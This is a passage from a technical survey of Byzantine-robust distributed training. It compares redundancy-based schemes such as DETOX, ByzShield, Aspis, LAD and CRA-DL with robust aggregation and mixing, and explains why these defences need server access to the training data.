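Computing took somewhat longer with DETOX because each worker processed 96 examples per round instead of 32, but aggregation took much less time. Communication time also fell, which is more surprising because every worker still sent one gradient of d numbers. Rajput and colleagues explain that the workers' finishing times varied more when each had more to compute, so fewer of them sent their gradients at the same moment and the network was less congested. Total traffic had not fallen, so a cluster without network congestion would not see the same gain.

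### When the attacker chooses the workers

DETOX allows Byzantine workers to know the model and the loss, and to collude. What they cannot do is choose their places in the groups. An omniscient adversary can, and would put exactly (r + 1)/2 Byzantine workers into each of as many groups as possible. For 45 workers, five of them Byzantine, the consequences are these:

| Copies | Number of votes | False votes, random groups (average) | False votes, omniscient adversary |
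|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 5 | 5 (11%) |
| 3 | 15 | 0.43 | 2 (13%) |
| 5 | 9 | 0.06 | 1 (11%) |
| 9 | 5 | 0.0005 | 1 (20%) |

Each additional pair of copies greatly reduces the share of false votes under random corruption, but under the omniscient adversary the share does not fall until there are eleven copies, when it drops to zero. In general, with r copies, this adversary controls a share of the votes about 2r/(r + 1) times the Byzantine share of the workers. That factor is 1.5 with three copies and approaches 2 with many. As a result, a median of votes with three copies can fail once the Byzantine share of the workers passes one third, while a median of single gradients can withstand a share of just under one half.

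That matters little if only one worker in 80 is Byzantine, because even double that share is only 2.5%, but it matters a great deal in small clusters with many Byzantine workers. Konstantinidis, Vaswani and Ramamoorthy later simulated a simple regression problem with 15 workers, six of which were Byzantine and sent reversed gradients. The adversary could control three of DETOX's five groups, and training diverged in all 100 runs.

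### Spreading the overlaps

Disjoint groups are vulnerable because workers in the same group share all their work. In a three-copy scheme, two Byzantine workers in the same group therefore control the result of every piece assigned to that group. *ByzShield* (Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy, 2020) proposes an assignment in which any two workers share very little work.

Their main construction uses Latin squares. A Latin square is a grid of symbols in which each symbol appears once in every row and once in every column, as the digits do in a sudoku. Take 15 workers, three copies and a batch divided into 25 pieces, numbered from 0 to 24 along the rows of a five-by-five grid. Rows and columns are numbered from 0 to 4. Each worker has two numbers, a from 1 to 3 and z from 0 to 4, and computes the piece in row i and column j if

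a·i + j leaves the remainder z when divided by 5.

The worker with a = 1 and z = 0 gets pieces 0, 9, 13, 17 and 21. The worker with a = 2 and z = 0 gets pieces 0, 8, 11, 19 and 22. They share only piece 0. Two workers with the same a never share a piece, because one sum cannot leave two different remainders. Two workers with different values of a share exactly one piece, because their equations have exactly one common solution.

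Two Byzantine workers can therefore outvote the honest holder of at most one piece in 25, or 4% of the batch. With disjoint groups, they could control one vote in five, or 20% of the batch. A third Byzantine worker raises the maximum to three false pieces, one for each pair of Byzantine workers.

For larger numbers, Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy obtain a limit by counting. Suppose s Byzantine workers hold l pieces each, m different pieces between them, and control the majority on c of these. Each controlled piece uses up at least (r + 1)/2 of their s·l copies, and each of the other m − c pieces uses at least one. Hence

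s·l ≥ c·(r + 1)/2 + (m − c), which gives c ≤ (s·l − m) / ((r − 1)/2)

The more different pieces the Byzantine workers hold, the fewer they can control. An assignment in which every small set of workers holds many different pieces corresponds to what mathematicians call an expander graph. For such graphs there is a known lower limit on m, which depends on an eigenvalue μ of a matrix built from the assignment table:

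m ≥ (s·l / r) / (μ + (1 − μ)·s/N)

For the Latin squares μ is 1/r, while for disjoint groups it is 1, the worst possible value. With 15 workers, three of them Byzantine, the Latin squares give m ≥ 10.7 and therefore c ≤ 4.3. An exhaustive search over all choices of three workers found that the true maximum of c is 3.

In ByzShield, the server takes a majority vote on each piece and then the coordinate-wise median of the winning gradients. In the example with 15 workers, the share of false gradients under the worst attack was on average 36% lower than with disjoint groups. The training experiments used ResNet-18, 25 workers and five copies of each of 25 pieces, with the Byzantine workers chosen to do the most damage. Under the A Little Is Enough attack, with three or five Byzantine workers, ByzShield's accuracy was on average at least 20% higher than that of either the plain median or DETOX.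 When nine Byzantine workers sent reversed gradients, three of DETOX's five votes returned false gradients and its accuracy stayed at 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. ByzShield still reached a fairly high accuracy under the same attack.

The defences that use copies did not always do better. The plain median beat DETOX when three Byzantine workers sent reversed gradients, and Multi-Krum without any copies beat ByzShield when nine did. Full training with ByzShield took 10.81 hours in one comparison, against 4 with DETOX and 3.14 with the plain median, partly because each ByzShield worker sent five gradients per round instead of one.

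### Finding the Byzantine workers by their disagreements

DETOX and ByzShield do not make full use of the votes, because the server could also record which workers disagreed with each other. *Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training* (Konstantinidis, Vaswani and Ramamoorthy, 2022) introduces two schemes based on this idea, Aspis and Aspis+.

Aspis creates one piece of work for every possible set of r workers. With 15 workers and three copies, that makes 455 pieces, and any two workers share 13 of them. The server draws a graph with a dot for each worker and joins two dots if those workers gave the same answer on every piece they share. Honest workers always agree with one another, so their dots form a clique (a group in which every pair is joined) of at least N − s dots.

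An honest worker can disagree only with Byzantine workers, of which there are at most s, so any worker that disagrees with more than s others must be Byzantine. If the attackers do not coordinate, and falsify everything they compute, each disagrees with all the honest workers. The honest workers then form the unique largest clique. The server ignores workers outside it and averages the remaining gradients, losing only the pieces that were held solely by Byzantine workers.

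Coordinated attackers can avoid this by limiting whom they contradict. Suppose workers 1, 2 and 3 of seven are Byzantine. They send the same false gradient only on pieces whose other holders are all among workers 4, 5 and 6, and they answer honestly on pieces they share with worker 7. The graph then contains two cliques of four, {1, 2, 3, 7} and {4, 5, 6, 7}, and the server cannot tell which is honest. It falls back on a majority vote for each piece, followed by a median.

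Even so, the attackers have had to restrain themselves. If they contradict more than s honest workers, they give themselves away. Konstantinidis and colleagues prove that the number of false pieces cannot exceed

½ · C(2s, r)

where C(2s, r) is the number of ways to choose r workers from 2s. The 2s workers are the s attackers and the s honest workers whom they contradict. Among the sets of r drawn from these, exactly half have a Byzantine majority, since r is odd and the two sides are equal in number. With 15 workers, three Byzantine workers and three copies, that is 10 pieces out of 455, or 2.2%.

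Both parts of the design reduce the share of votes that attackers control. Disjoint groups would let these three attackers control 20% of the votes. Giving a piece to every trio, without checking for agreement, would reduce that to 8.1%, because only 37 of the 455 trios contain two or more of them. Adding the agreement check reduces it to 2.2%.

The table gives the percentage of gradients that are false after voting, with 15 workers and three copies. The second column is an average over random choices of Byzantine workers. Before any agreement check, this average is the same however the copies are assigned. The other columns are worst cases reported by Konstantinidis and colleagues.

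| Byzantine workers | Three copies, random corruption | No copies | DETOX, worst case | ByzShield, worst case | Aspis, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9 | 13.3 | 20 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 8.1 | 20 | 20 | 12 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 15.4 | 26.7 | 40 | 20 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 24.2 | 33.3 | 40 | 32 | 13.2 |
| 6 | 34.1 | 40 | 60 | 48 | 24.2 |
| 7 | 44.6 | 46.7 | 60 | 56 | 40 |

Careful assignment therefore changes how much an attacker gains by choosing which workers to corrupt, but not the average share of false gradients when workers are corrupted at random. With six or more Byzantine workers, ByzShield leaves a larger share of false gradients than a scheme without copies, while Aspis still leaves a smaller one. An omniscient adversary does less damage to Aspis than random corruption does, on average, to a scheme that only votes.

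In training experiments with 15 workers, under A Little Is Enough and the worst choice of two or four Byzantine workers, Aspis had an average accuracy advantage of at least 35% over the median and DETOX. Part of this may come from its larger batches, which held 14,560 images while the others' held 480. A larger batch reduces the random variation that can mask false gradients. Aspis did not do as well under the reversed-gradient attack, where its batches held 1,365 images, still nearly three times as many as the others'. The researchers blame the large batches that an assignment with 455 pieces requires, since these can slow training and make the model generalise less well.

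Finding the largest clique is hard in general, but with 100 workers it took at most 15 milliseconds. The number of pieces is a more serious limit, because it rises from 455 for 15 workers to 1,330 for 21, and the batch must contain at least one example for each piece. Every worker also sends a separate gradient for each of its pieces, which comes to 91 gradients per worker in the 15-worker cluster. Training took up to five times as long as with other schemes.

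### Collecting evidence over several rounds

Aspis+ needs far fewer pieces because it spreads the comparisons across rounds. It assigns pieces so that every pair of workers shares the same small number of them. With seven workers and three copies of each piece, seven pieces are enough for every pair to share exactly one. The server shuffles the workers' positions in every round, records who has disagreed with whom, and excludes anyone who has disagreed with more than s others. After a set number of rounds, it wipes the record and starts again.

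Suppose workers 1 and 2 are Byzantine and falsify a piece only when they can outvote its third holder. They share a piece with worker 3 in the first round, worker 7 in the second and worker 5 in the third, and win all three votes. But each has now disagreed with three workers, and an honest worker would disagree with at most the two Byzantine ones, so the server excludes workers 1 and 2. Without shuffling, they could have outvoted worker 3 in every round and never been detected.

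With 15 workers, Aspis+ needed 35 pieces instead of 455. In tests where the Byzantine workers were chosen at random and replaced every 50 rounds, it found all of them within about five rounds. Konstantinidis and colleagues recommend it for clusters whose failures are not deliberate. Aspis+ lacks Aspis's worst-case guarantee, and an attacker who could switch workers every round would leave the server little evidence.

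### Which adversary should the server expect?

All three schemes assume an honest server that owns the data and can send any piece to any worker. They differ mainly in what they assume about the attacker, and each stronger guarantee requires more messages. All three use the same amount of gradient computation for a given batch. The last row of this table is for 15 workers and three copies.

| | DETOX | ByzShield | Aspis |
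|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the Byzantine workers | Chance | The attacker, who knows the assignment and can choose again each round | The attacker, who knows the assignment and can choose again each round |
| Copies | 3 in tests; at least 3 + 2·log₂(s) for the corollary | 3 or 5 in tests | 3 in tests |
| Guarantee on false gradients after voting | Few, with high probability, if at most 1 worker in 80 is Byzantine | An upper limit for every choice of workers, from the expander argument | At most ½·C(2s, r) pieces for every choice of workers |
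| Gradients each worker sends per round | 1 | 5 | 91 |

Random corruption is a fair description of faulty hardware, since a memory chip's chance of failing does not depend on which group its machine is in. It can also describe deliberate attackers, if they have to choose their machines before the server draws the groups and the server keeps the groups secret. An attacker who sees the group assignment and can still break into more machines is close to the omniscient adversary.

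The word "omniscient" can hide this difference in timing. *Supervised Distributed Computing* (2026) assumes an adversary who knows the system's complete past and present state and coordinates all the dishonest workers, but cannot predict the supervisor's future random choices. The supervisor draws a worker at random for each task, and the probability of drawing a dishonest one has a known upper bound, which may exceed one half. Complete knowledge of the system therefore helps this adversary much less than it helps the attacker in ByzShield's model, who chooses which workers to corrupt after seeing the assignment.

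Protection also depends on how long the same workers remain Byzantine. Li, Xiao and Skoglund (2025), in *Coded Robust Aggregation for Distributed Learning under Byzantine Attacks*, treat identities that change at random in every round as the strongest form of attack, because the server cannot gather evidence against anyone. This is true for schemes like Aspis+, but a fixed set of well-placed attackers does more harm to disjoint voting groups than a set that changes at random. Their own scheme uses overlapping data to make honest messages more alike before robust aggregation, and does not use voting. Li, Allouah and colleagues (2026) propose a scheme that uses overlapping data for the same purpose in *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Training*.

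Some attacks can be detected without copies. *SENTINEL* (2026) presents a method for training language models on scattered machines, where each stage of the model has its own group of workers. The method compares each worker's submissions with a running average. In most of the tests, three of the eight workers at each stage were malicious, and the method remained effective when up to 60% of the malicious workers colluded. Comparing each submission only with the group's current average was not enough to stop the attacks. Checking against a running average avoids repeated work, but it relies on malicious messages looking unusual, whereas a server with copies can directly compare two results of the same computation.

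## What does shuffling the data add?

Shuffling makes honest workers' results more alike, or at least makes their differences change from round to round. Either effect makes it harder for an attacker to hide a false result or keep spoiling the same part of the data. Shuffling alone does not recover the exact gradient, but it can reduce the number of copies a server needs for a good approximation.

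Researchers use the word for several operations, which differ in whether they need access to the training data:

| Operation | What the server shuffles | Access to the data |
|---|---|---|
| Moving data | Training examples, which travel to other workers | The server holds the data or can make workers pass them on |
| Reassigning tasks | Instructions about which data each worker should use next | Every worker already holds all the data it may have to use |
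| Mixing updates | The results that workers have sent | None |

Moving data and reassigning tasks change the gradients in the same way. Moving data uses the network at every shuffle, while reassigning tasks needs one large transfer at the start and enough storage on every worker to hold the data. Neither method suits federated clients, because their data stay where they are. Mixing updates suits them, but only if the server can access each update separately.

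### How unlike data shelter an attacker

A robust rule works well when honest results lie close together, because a false result then either stands out or does little harm. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, measure how well a rule copes with spread by a number κ. A rule F is κ-robust if, for any N vectors and any N − s of them,

‖F(x₁, …, x_N) − x̄‖² ≤ κ · V

Here x̄ is the average of the chosen N − s vectors, and V is their average squared distance from x̄. The server does not know which workers are honest, so the inequality must hold for every choice. A smaller κ means a better rule.

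In the earlier five-worker example, the honest workers first sent 1.8, 1.9, 2.1 and 2.2, for which V is 0.025. When their data differed more, they sent −1, 0.5, 4 and 4.5. The average was still 2.0, but V rose to 5.375, 215 times as large. The same rule's error may be nearly 15 times as large.

No rule can have a κ below s/(N − 2s). Suppose four of five workers send 0 and the fifth sends 1. If the fifth is Byzantine, the four honest workers agree, so V is zero and the rule must return 0. But the rule receives the same values if the fifth is honest and one of the workers sending 0 is Byzantine. The honest average is then 0.25 and V is 0.1875, so returning 0 gives a squared error of 0.0625, a third of V. κ must therefore be at least 1/3, which equals s/(N − 2s) for N = 5 and s = 1.

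With 100 workers, ten of them Byzantine, this lower limit is 0.125. Allouah and colleagues prove a κ of 0.84 for the trimmed mean, 5.1 for the coordinate-wise median and 6.75 for Krum. The median does badly when honest workers split into two groups. If half of them send −1 and half send 1, their average is 0, but a single attacker who also sends 1 makes the median 1.

These errors carry over to the trained model. Let G² be an upper limit on V for the honest workers' gradients, whatever the model's parameters. Allouah and colleagues prove that after T steps of gradient descent with a κ-robust rule, the server can find a model whose squared gradient is at most

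4κG² + C/T

where C depends on the loss and the starting point. More training removes the second term but not the first. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, prove that every algorithm has such an error floor, of the order of G²·s/N, however long it runs. An unusual update may come from an attacker or from an honest worker with rare data, and the server cannot tell which. If it ignores the update it may lose the rare data, and if it accepts the update it may let in the attack.

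The floor disappears if one model can fit every worker's data at once, since all the honest gradients shrink to zero together. Karimireddy and colleagues consider this realistic for neural networks with very many parameters, and they prove convergence to the optimum in that case if the disagreement stays small enough relative to the average gradient. *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) combines the two assumptions by requiring V to be at most G² + B²·‖∇‖², where ∇ is the honest workers' average gradient. A bound of G² alone is too strict even for ordinary least-squares regression, because the workers' disagreement can grow without limit as the parameters move away from the solution.

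### Mixing the updates at the server

Bucketing, the remedy from Karimireddy and colleagues, needs only the updates. The server sorts them at random into buckets of b, averages each bucket and applies a robust rule to the averages. DETOX also averages within clusters and applies a robust rule, but only after voting has removed most false gradients. Bucketing divides the expected squared spread by b, but because it has no vote, it can also multiply the attackers' share by b. With 25 workers, five of them Byzantine, buckets of two give 13 averages, of which up to five are false. Buckets of three give nine averages, so five false ones would be a majority.

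Robust rules can need this help even when nobody attacks. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with 20 honest workers. The workers held different digits, and some digits were much rarer than others. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, but the median reached only 80.4% because it ignored the rarer digits. Buckets of two raised the median's accuracy to 95.6%.

They also devised an attack, called mimic, in which all the Byzantine workers copy one honest worker. Every message is then a genuine gradient, but the server gives that worker's data far too much weight. With five attackers among 25 workers, Krum's accuracy fell to 37.3% and the median's to 64.3%, while plain averaging still reached 92.7%. Buckets of two raised Krum to 53.2% and the median to 78.6%. (In a scheme that assigns copies, the trick would fail, because other workers with the same piece would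 report a different gradient.)

Nearest-neighbour mixing, which Allouah and colleagues introduced, uses no randomness. The server replaces each vector with the average of the N − s vectors nearest to it, counting the vector itself, and then applies a robust rule. Suppose the honest workers send −1, 0.5, 4 and 4.5 and the attacker sends −23. Each honest vector is replaced with the average of the four honest vectors, 2.0, so the median is also 2.0. Without mixing, the median would be 0.5. But if the attacker sends −2, that value is close enough to enter some of the honest vectors' averages, and the median becomes 0.375, slightly worse than without mixing.

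Mixing changes a rule's κ to at most 8s(κ + 1)/(N − s). If attackers are a small share of the workers, this brings the median and Krum within a constant factor of the best possible κ. With one attacker among 100 workers, the median's proven κ falls from 4.1 to 0.41. With ten attackers it rises slightly, from 5.1 to 5.4, so the theorem guarantees no improvement.

In practice, mixing helped with a larger share of attackers. Allouah and colleagues trained on handwritten digits with 17 workers whose data differed greatly, and four of the workers were Byzantine. The table gives the lowest accuracy, in per cent, across five attacks. Training without attackers reached 98.0% accuracy.

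| Robust rule | Rule alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |

Bucketing made the geometric median's worst result worse, because an unlucky draw can spread the attackers over many buckets. Nearest-neighbour mixing did best with every rule, although *ProDiGy* notes that it needs more computation than bucketing. Accuracy with mixing was still at least 19 points lower than in training without attackers. Rearranging the updates cannot show the server what another worker would compute from an unusual worker's data.

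### Drawing the tasks afresh in every round

If every worker holds the whole dataset, the server can draw at random which part each one uses next. Honest gradients may still differ within a round as much as they would without shuffling. But because no worker is tied to unusual data, these differences are random noise rather than lasting, and each honest worker's gradients average out to the full gradient over many rounds.

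Fresh draws also prevent an attacker from keeping a favourable position. In a fixed assignment without copies, a Byzantine worker can suppress its own part of the data throughout training. With new draws, it gets a different part each time, and other workers handle the old one. Redrawing does not reduce the average number of false results. In the earlier example with 45 workers, DETOX's fixed groups produce false votes in every round of about 40% of runs. If DETOX redrew its groups each round, nearly every run would have false votes in about 40% of its rounds. Fresh draws also do not help against an attacker who can corrupt new workers after seeing each draw.

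Averaging over time can remove noise, but not lasting differences between workers. With momentum, each worker sends a running average of its past gradients. If workers keep separate data, this removes only sampling noise. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026), which tested 17 workers with four Byzantine ones, found that momentum dampened this noise but could not remove the error caused by differences between workers' data. Where the momentum is kept also matters. In *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025), methods that kept it at the workers were harmed most by such differences, and one was up to 6.65 percentage points less accurate than its server-side counterpart.

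If all honest workers sample from the whole dataset, G is zero. In Allouah and colleagues' theorem for momentum, every remaining error term then shrinks as training continues. In theory, a data centre could therefore remove the error floor without computing anything twice. But this relies on the same workers being honest throughout, since a worker that was Byzantine until recently may have a corrupted running average.

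### LAD: averaging several subsets in one round

LAD, a 2026 method by Li and colleagues, averages within each round, so it does not depend on a worker's history.

1. Before training, the server divides the dataset into N subsets and gives every worker a copy of all of them.
2. It defines N overlapping tasks. Task 1 covers places 1 to c in a list of subsets, task 2 covers places 2 to c + 1, and so on, wrapping around at the end.
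3. In each round, the server broadcasts the model and a new random order for the list. It also gives each worker a randomly drawn task, with no two workers getting the same one.
4. Each honest worker computes the gradients of its c subsets and sends their average, a single vector of d numbers.
5. The server combines the N vectors with a κ-robust rule, such as the trimmed mean, and updates the model.

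Each subset goes to c workers, so c is also the replication factor. The tasks overlap as in DRACO's cyclic code, but the server neither votes nor decodes. Workers send different averages, and the copies only bring those averages closer together.

Suppose the gradients of five subsets are −1, 0.5, 2, 4 and 4.5, with an average of 2.0. If c is 2 and the random order is −1, 4.5, 0.5, 4, 2, the averages for the five tasks are 1.75, 2.5, 2.25, 3 and 0.5. A single Byzantine worker can then place the median only between 1.75 and 2.5, whichever task it receives. If each worker instead computed one subset and the attacker had the one with gradient 2, it could place the median anywhere from 0.5 to 4.

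Let μ be the average gradient of all the subsets, and let β² be an upper limit on the average squared distance of a subset's gradient from μ. Li and colleagues prove that an honest worker's message gᵢ satisfies

E‖gᵢ − μ‖² ≤ (N − c)·β² / (c·(N − 1))

This is the usual formula for the variance of a sample average. Averaging c values divides the variance by c, and the factor (N − c)/(N − 1) reflects that the worker never draws the same subset twice in a round. For 100 workers it gives:

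| Subsets per worker, c | Calculation | Limit on the squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 / (1 · 99) | β² |
| 5 | 95 / (5 · 99) | 0.19 β² |
| 100 | 0 / (100 · 99) | 0 |

With c = 1 there is no redundancy, and shuffling alone leaves the single-round limit at β². With c = 5, each worker does five times the work and the limit falls by 81%. With c = 100, every worker processes all the data, so all honest workers send the same message and any κ-robust rule must return the exact gradient.

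Li and colleagues show that the cyclic pattern minimises the expected variation in the honest workers' combined average, but their proof uses only the fact that every subset has the same number of copies. Any other table that meets this condition would do as well.

They also compare LAD's error with the floor for robust aggregation alone. With 100 workers, 35 of them Byzantine, and κ = 1.5, they conclude that c = 3 is enough to make LAD's error smaller. This is only a rough guide because the comparison leaves out constant factors. The convergence theorem also has a condition that, for these numbers, holds only when c is at least 4.

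### What compression adds to the error

LAD's messages are as long as ordinary gradients. Com-LAD, a variant in the same paper, shortens them by having each worker compress its average before sending it. The compression must be unbiased, meaning right on average, and its error must satisfy

E‖C(g) − g‖² ≤ δ·‖g‖²

where C(g) is the compressed version of g and δ is a constant. In random sparsification, a worker keeps m randomly chosen entries out of d, multiplies them by d/m and sets the rest to zero, so δ is d/m − 1.

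Compression brings back some of the spread that averaging removed. Suppose two honest workers both have the gradient (4, 4), and each sends only one entry, doubled to keep the message correct on average. One may send (8, 0) and the other (0, 8). Such differences between honest messages can make an attacker's message harder to detect. Com-LAD's error bound therefore has an extra term proportional to δ/c. More copies of the data shrink this term, but it does not reach zero even when every worker processes all the data.

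The theorem applies only when compression is very light. In Li and colleagues' experiment with Com-LAD, 30 of the 100 workers were Byzantine, c was 3, and workers kept 30 of 100 entries, which makes δ about 2.3. The theorem would then require a κ below 0.0032, but no rule can have a κ below 0.75. One step in the proof overestimates the size of the averaged gradients, but using a tighter estimate from elsewhere in the paper raises the threshold only to about 0.1.

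Other methods handle compression with weaker assumptions. In *Variance Reduction Is an Antidote to Byzantine Workers*, Gorbunov, Horváth and colleagues (2022) analyse a method in which workers usually send compressed changes in their gradients instead of the gradients themselves. The method uses no copies, so the heterogeneity floor remains. If workers use all their data in every step, compression multiplies that floor by up to 1 + δ, or about 3.3 when they keep 30% of the entries. Gorbunov and colleagues also point out that an earlier theorem by Zhu and Ling applies only when workers barely compress their messages.

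### A hundred workers and a hundred examples

Li and colleagues tested LAD on a synthetic linear regression problem with 100 workers, 100 parameters and 100 training examples, so each subset was a single example. Twenty Byzantine workers sent their true messages multiplied by −2. DRACO, which needs 41 copies for exact recovery against 20 attackers, reached the lowest training loss. LAD came very close with c = 20, using about half the computation. LAD also beat the trimmed mean without redundancy, and adding nearest-neighbour mixing improved LAD further. LAD's advantage grew when the examples were less alike.

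In the compressed experiment, Com-LAD with a trimmed mean did slightly worse than an existing method that discards updates according to their size. Adding nearest-neighbour mixing made Com-LAD clearly the best of the methods tested. The comparison excluded DRACO because its decoder cannot handle compressed messages.

These experiments support the mechanism but provide very little evidence about large models. Linear regression has a bowl-shaped loss, and a hundred examples take almost no space to copy to every worker. The researchers tried only one attack, a crude one, and reported training loss but not performance on new data. They also counted rounds instead of computation, although a worker with c = 20 computes twenty gradients per round. For a model with billions of parameters, where computing gradients accounts for most of the computation, twenty copies would be infeasible in most data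 centres. LAD with three to five copies would be more plausible, but these experiments do not show how it would perform on a neural network.

### Storing only part of the data

CRA-DL, a 2025 scheme by Li and colleagues, uses the same idea without giving every worker the whole dataset. The server divides the data into M subsets and gives each worker a fixed set of k subsets, chosen so that any two workers share about k²/M. In each round, a worker computes the gradients of all its subsets, divides each by the number of workers that hold that subset, and sends the sum. The server then applies a robust rule, as in LAD.

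Since the assignment never changes, the analysis relies on the Byzantine workers changing at random each round, so that no subset stays under their control. In LAD, the server randomizes the assignment instead, so its theorem also holds when the Byzantine workers stay the same. This requires more storage, because each worker holds N subsets even if it uses only c of them per round.

CRA-DL's error floor is roughly proportional to 1 − k/M when k is close to M, and it reaches zero when every worker holds all the data. The theorem guarantees little at low redundancy. For a regression with 100 workers and 100 parameters, using the coordinate-wise median, the theorem's condition holds only if each worker has more than 95% of the subsets. The theorem is probably too pessimistic, since averaging k randomly chosen subsets should typically divide the squared spread by about k, as in LAD.

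The experiments used much less redundancy than that. In a regression of this size with 1,000 subsets, each worker held 40, so each subset had four copies on average. With ten Byzantine workers, training went almost as well as without an attack. Li and colleagues compare this with a coding method that needs 110 subsets per worker, or eleven copies of each subset. Eleven is the s + 1 copies needed to tolerate s Byzantine workers when the server can recompute doubtful results, while voting alone would take 21.

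With 20 Byzantine workers, CRA-DL even did better than a server that was told which workers were Byzantine and ignored them. That server had no copies of those workers' data, so ignoring them also meant losing the data.

CRA-DL has also been tested in a small experiment, in which 100 workers trained a neural network to classify handwritten digits. There were ten copies of each data subset, and 20 Byzantine workers reversed the sign of their messages. When each subset contained only one digit, the median without redundancy did worse than plain averaging, and CRA-DL did best. Classifying handwritten digits is an easy task, and sign reversal is one of the easier attacks to resist, so the experiment doesn't show how well a few copies would protect a larger model from an attack like A Little Is Enough.

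## Why do these defences need access to the data?

Redundancy works only if several workers compute on the same data, and in federated learning the server cannot arrange that. The argument has four steps:

1. A vote can expose a false answer only if several workers answer the same question.
2. In training, the question is what the gradient is on certain examples, given certain parameters. Workers therefore answer the same question only if they have the same data.
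3. Each federated client holds private examples that no other client has. Only that client can compute their gradient, so r = 1.
4. Exact recovery needs r to be at least 2s + 1. With r = 1 this gives s = 0, so the server cannot tolerate even one Byzantine client.

With a single copy of the data (r = 1), the server cannot even detect a false answer. If one hospital sends −23 while the others send about 2, no one else can compute that hospital's gradient to check whether it is Byzantine or just has unusual patients. Robust aggregation still works in this case and would limit the effect of the −23, but it would do so even if the hospital were honest.

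### Codes and similar data

Some redundant schemes do not use voting, but they still need shared data. The lower bound of 2s + 1 copies applies to every code that recovers the exact gradient, including DRACO's cyclic code. LAD does not try to recover the exact gradient, so the bound does not apply to it, but its workers average over several subsets of the data, which a client with only its own examples cannot do.

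Exact recovery is impossible if clients hold similar rather than identical data, though similarity may still support a weaker guarantee. Two clients that draw many examples from the same source will send similar gradients, but not equal ones, so the server would have to accept answers that are close enough, as with rounding differences.

### Sharing part of the data

The third step fails if clients can share some of their data. In *Approximate Gradient Coding for Privacy-Flexible Federated Learning with Non-IID Data*, Makkonen, Niemelä and colleagues (2024) assume that a proportion c of each client's examples is not private. Some data may not be sensitive, and some participants may agree to reveal data for payment or a better model. Before training, each client sends its non-private examples to d other clients chosen at random, so there are d + 1 copies of each shared example and one of each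 private example.

The scheme is meant for clients that drop out and for uneven data, and it does not defend against Byzantine clients. It does reduce the differences between clients. Makkonen and colleagues measure how far each class of examples is from being spread evenly over the N clients, using a squared distance. If each class has many examples, sharing multiplies the expected distance by about

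(N − 1 − dc)² / ((1 + dc)² · (N − 1)²)

If each of ten clients shares a fifth of its data with two others, dc is 0.4 and the factor is 0.47. The imbalance falls by more than half, while total stored data grows by 40%. The reduction assumes that the shareable examples include the same proportion of every class. If hospitals share only routine cases, the rare ones are not redistributed.

The server in this scheme cannot take a vote on the shared examples, even though three copies of each would otherwise be enough to tolerate one Byzantine client. Each client sends a single weighted sum over all its examples, so the server cannot separate the shared part from the private part. Suppose instead that three hospitals pool a fifth of their records and report the gradient of the pool separately. The server can now take a vote on the pool, but a Byzantine hospital can report the correct gradient there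 and falsify the gradient of its private records. The vote would not detect this, so four fifths of the hospital's data would remain unprotected.

If the three hospitals shared all their records, the vote would cover every record and could correct one false answer. But each hospital would have to trust the other two with all its patients' data. A few institutions might accept that under a contract, but sharing the data removes much of the reason for using federated learning.

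### Public data and accidental duplicates

Public data remove this obstacle because every participant can access all the training examples. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for groups that pool their computers to train a model on a public dataset without a trusted server. The participants jointly run a random number generator that determines which examples each one uses in a round, so an attacker cannot choose a convenient batch. Normally only one participant computes on a batch, but any other can repeat the calculation because the examples and the random seed are public.

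This means r = 1 is a fatal limit only when nobody can make another copy. Gorbunov and colleagues trained a language model, ALBERT-large, with almost half the participants malicious. They also note that without shared data, no method can guarantee whatever accuracy the user wants, which is the error floor that Karimireddy and colleagues established. The method from Gorbunov and colleagues suits volunteers who contribute computing power, but it cannot check gradients from private medical records or messages.

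Federated clients may also have duplicates by chance. Many people type the same short messages, and two hospitals may hold the same scan of a patient who changed doctors. But the server cannot look for duplicates without information about the data, and a client's message usually combines many examples. Suppose two clients share an example with gradient 3. The first client's other examples have gradients 1 and 2, and the second's have gradients 4 and 8, so the clients send averages of 2 and 5. Even if the server knew about the duplicate, it could not use these averages to check either client.

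### Three powers of the server

"Access to the data" can mean three different powers:

- Reading means that the server can open the examples and compute gradients itself.
- Assigning means that it can decide which workers compute on each piece of data.
- Reassigning means that it can change those decisions during training.

In most of the published schemes, the server owns the data and has all three. The methods themselves often need less:

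| Defence | Reading | Assigning | Reassigning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust aggregation, with or without bucketing | No | No | No |
| DRACO | No | Yes | No |
| CRA-DL | No | Yes | No |
| DETOX | No | Yes | Yes, with a new batch each round |
| Aspis+ | No | Yes | Yes, by shuffling the workers' positions |
| LAD | No | Yes | Yes, by sending new task numbers |
| Voting groups with checks by the server | Yes | Yes | No |

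The last row refers to *Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding through Local Gradient Computations* (2024). In that scheme, the server gives the same examples to groups of at least s + 1 workers and computes some gradients itself to settle disagreements. Because the server can read the data, the scheme needs fewer copies than a vote would.

A majority vote compares gradients and doesn't use the examples they were computed from. The server could therefore run the vote without being able to read the data, if workers sent encrypted copies of their data to one another. But a hospital checking another hospital's gradient would still have to read that hospital's records, unless it could compute on them in encoded form. Redundancy most needs a server that can assign work, and a federated server has very little power to do so. It can choose which clients take part in a round, but not which data they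 use.

Some guarantees depend more than others on reassigning examples every round. DETOX's votes would work just as well if each group kept a fixed part of the dataset. But its theorem on the final error assumes that each example's gradient is a random draw whose mean is the full gradient. A group that always held unusual examples would break that assumption, even if all its members were honest. A phone would have to store every other user's examples to take part in LAD.

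Rajput and colleagues, who designed DETOX, wrote that it "requires the PS to be the owner of the data", where PS stands for parameter server, and left a federated version for future work. Konstantinidis and colleagues wrote that all work in their area, including their own, assumes a reliable server that has the global dataset. They added that their methods and those they compared them with "do not apply to federated learning", because they had not assumed privacy.

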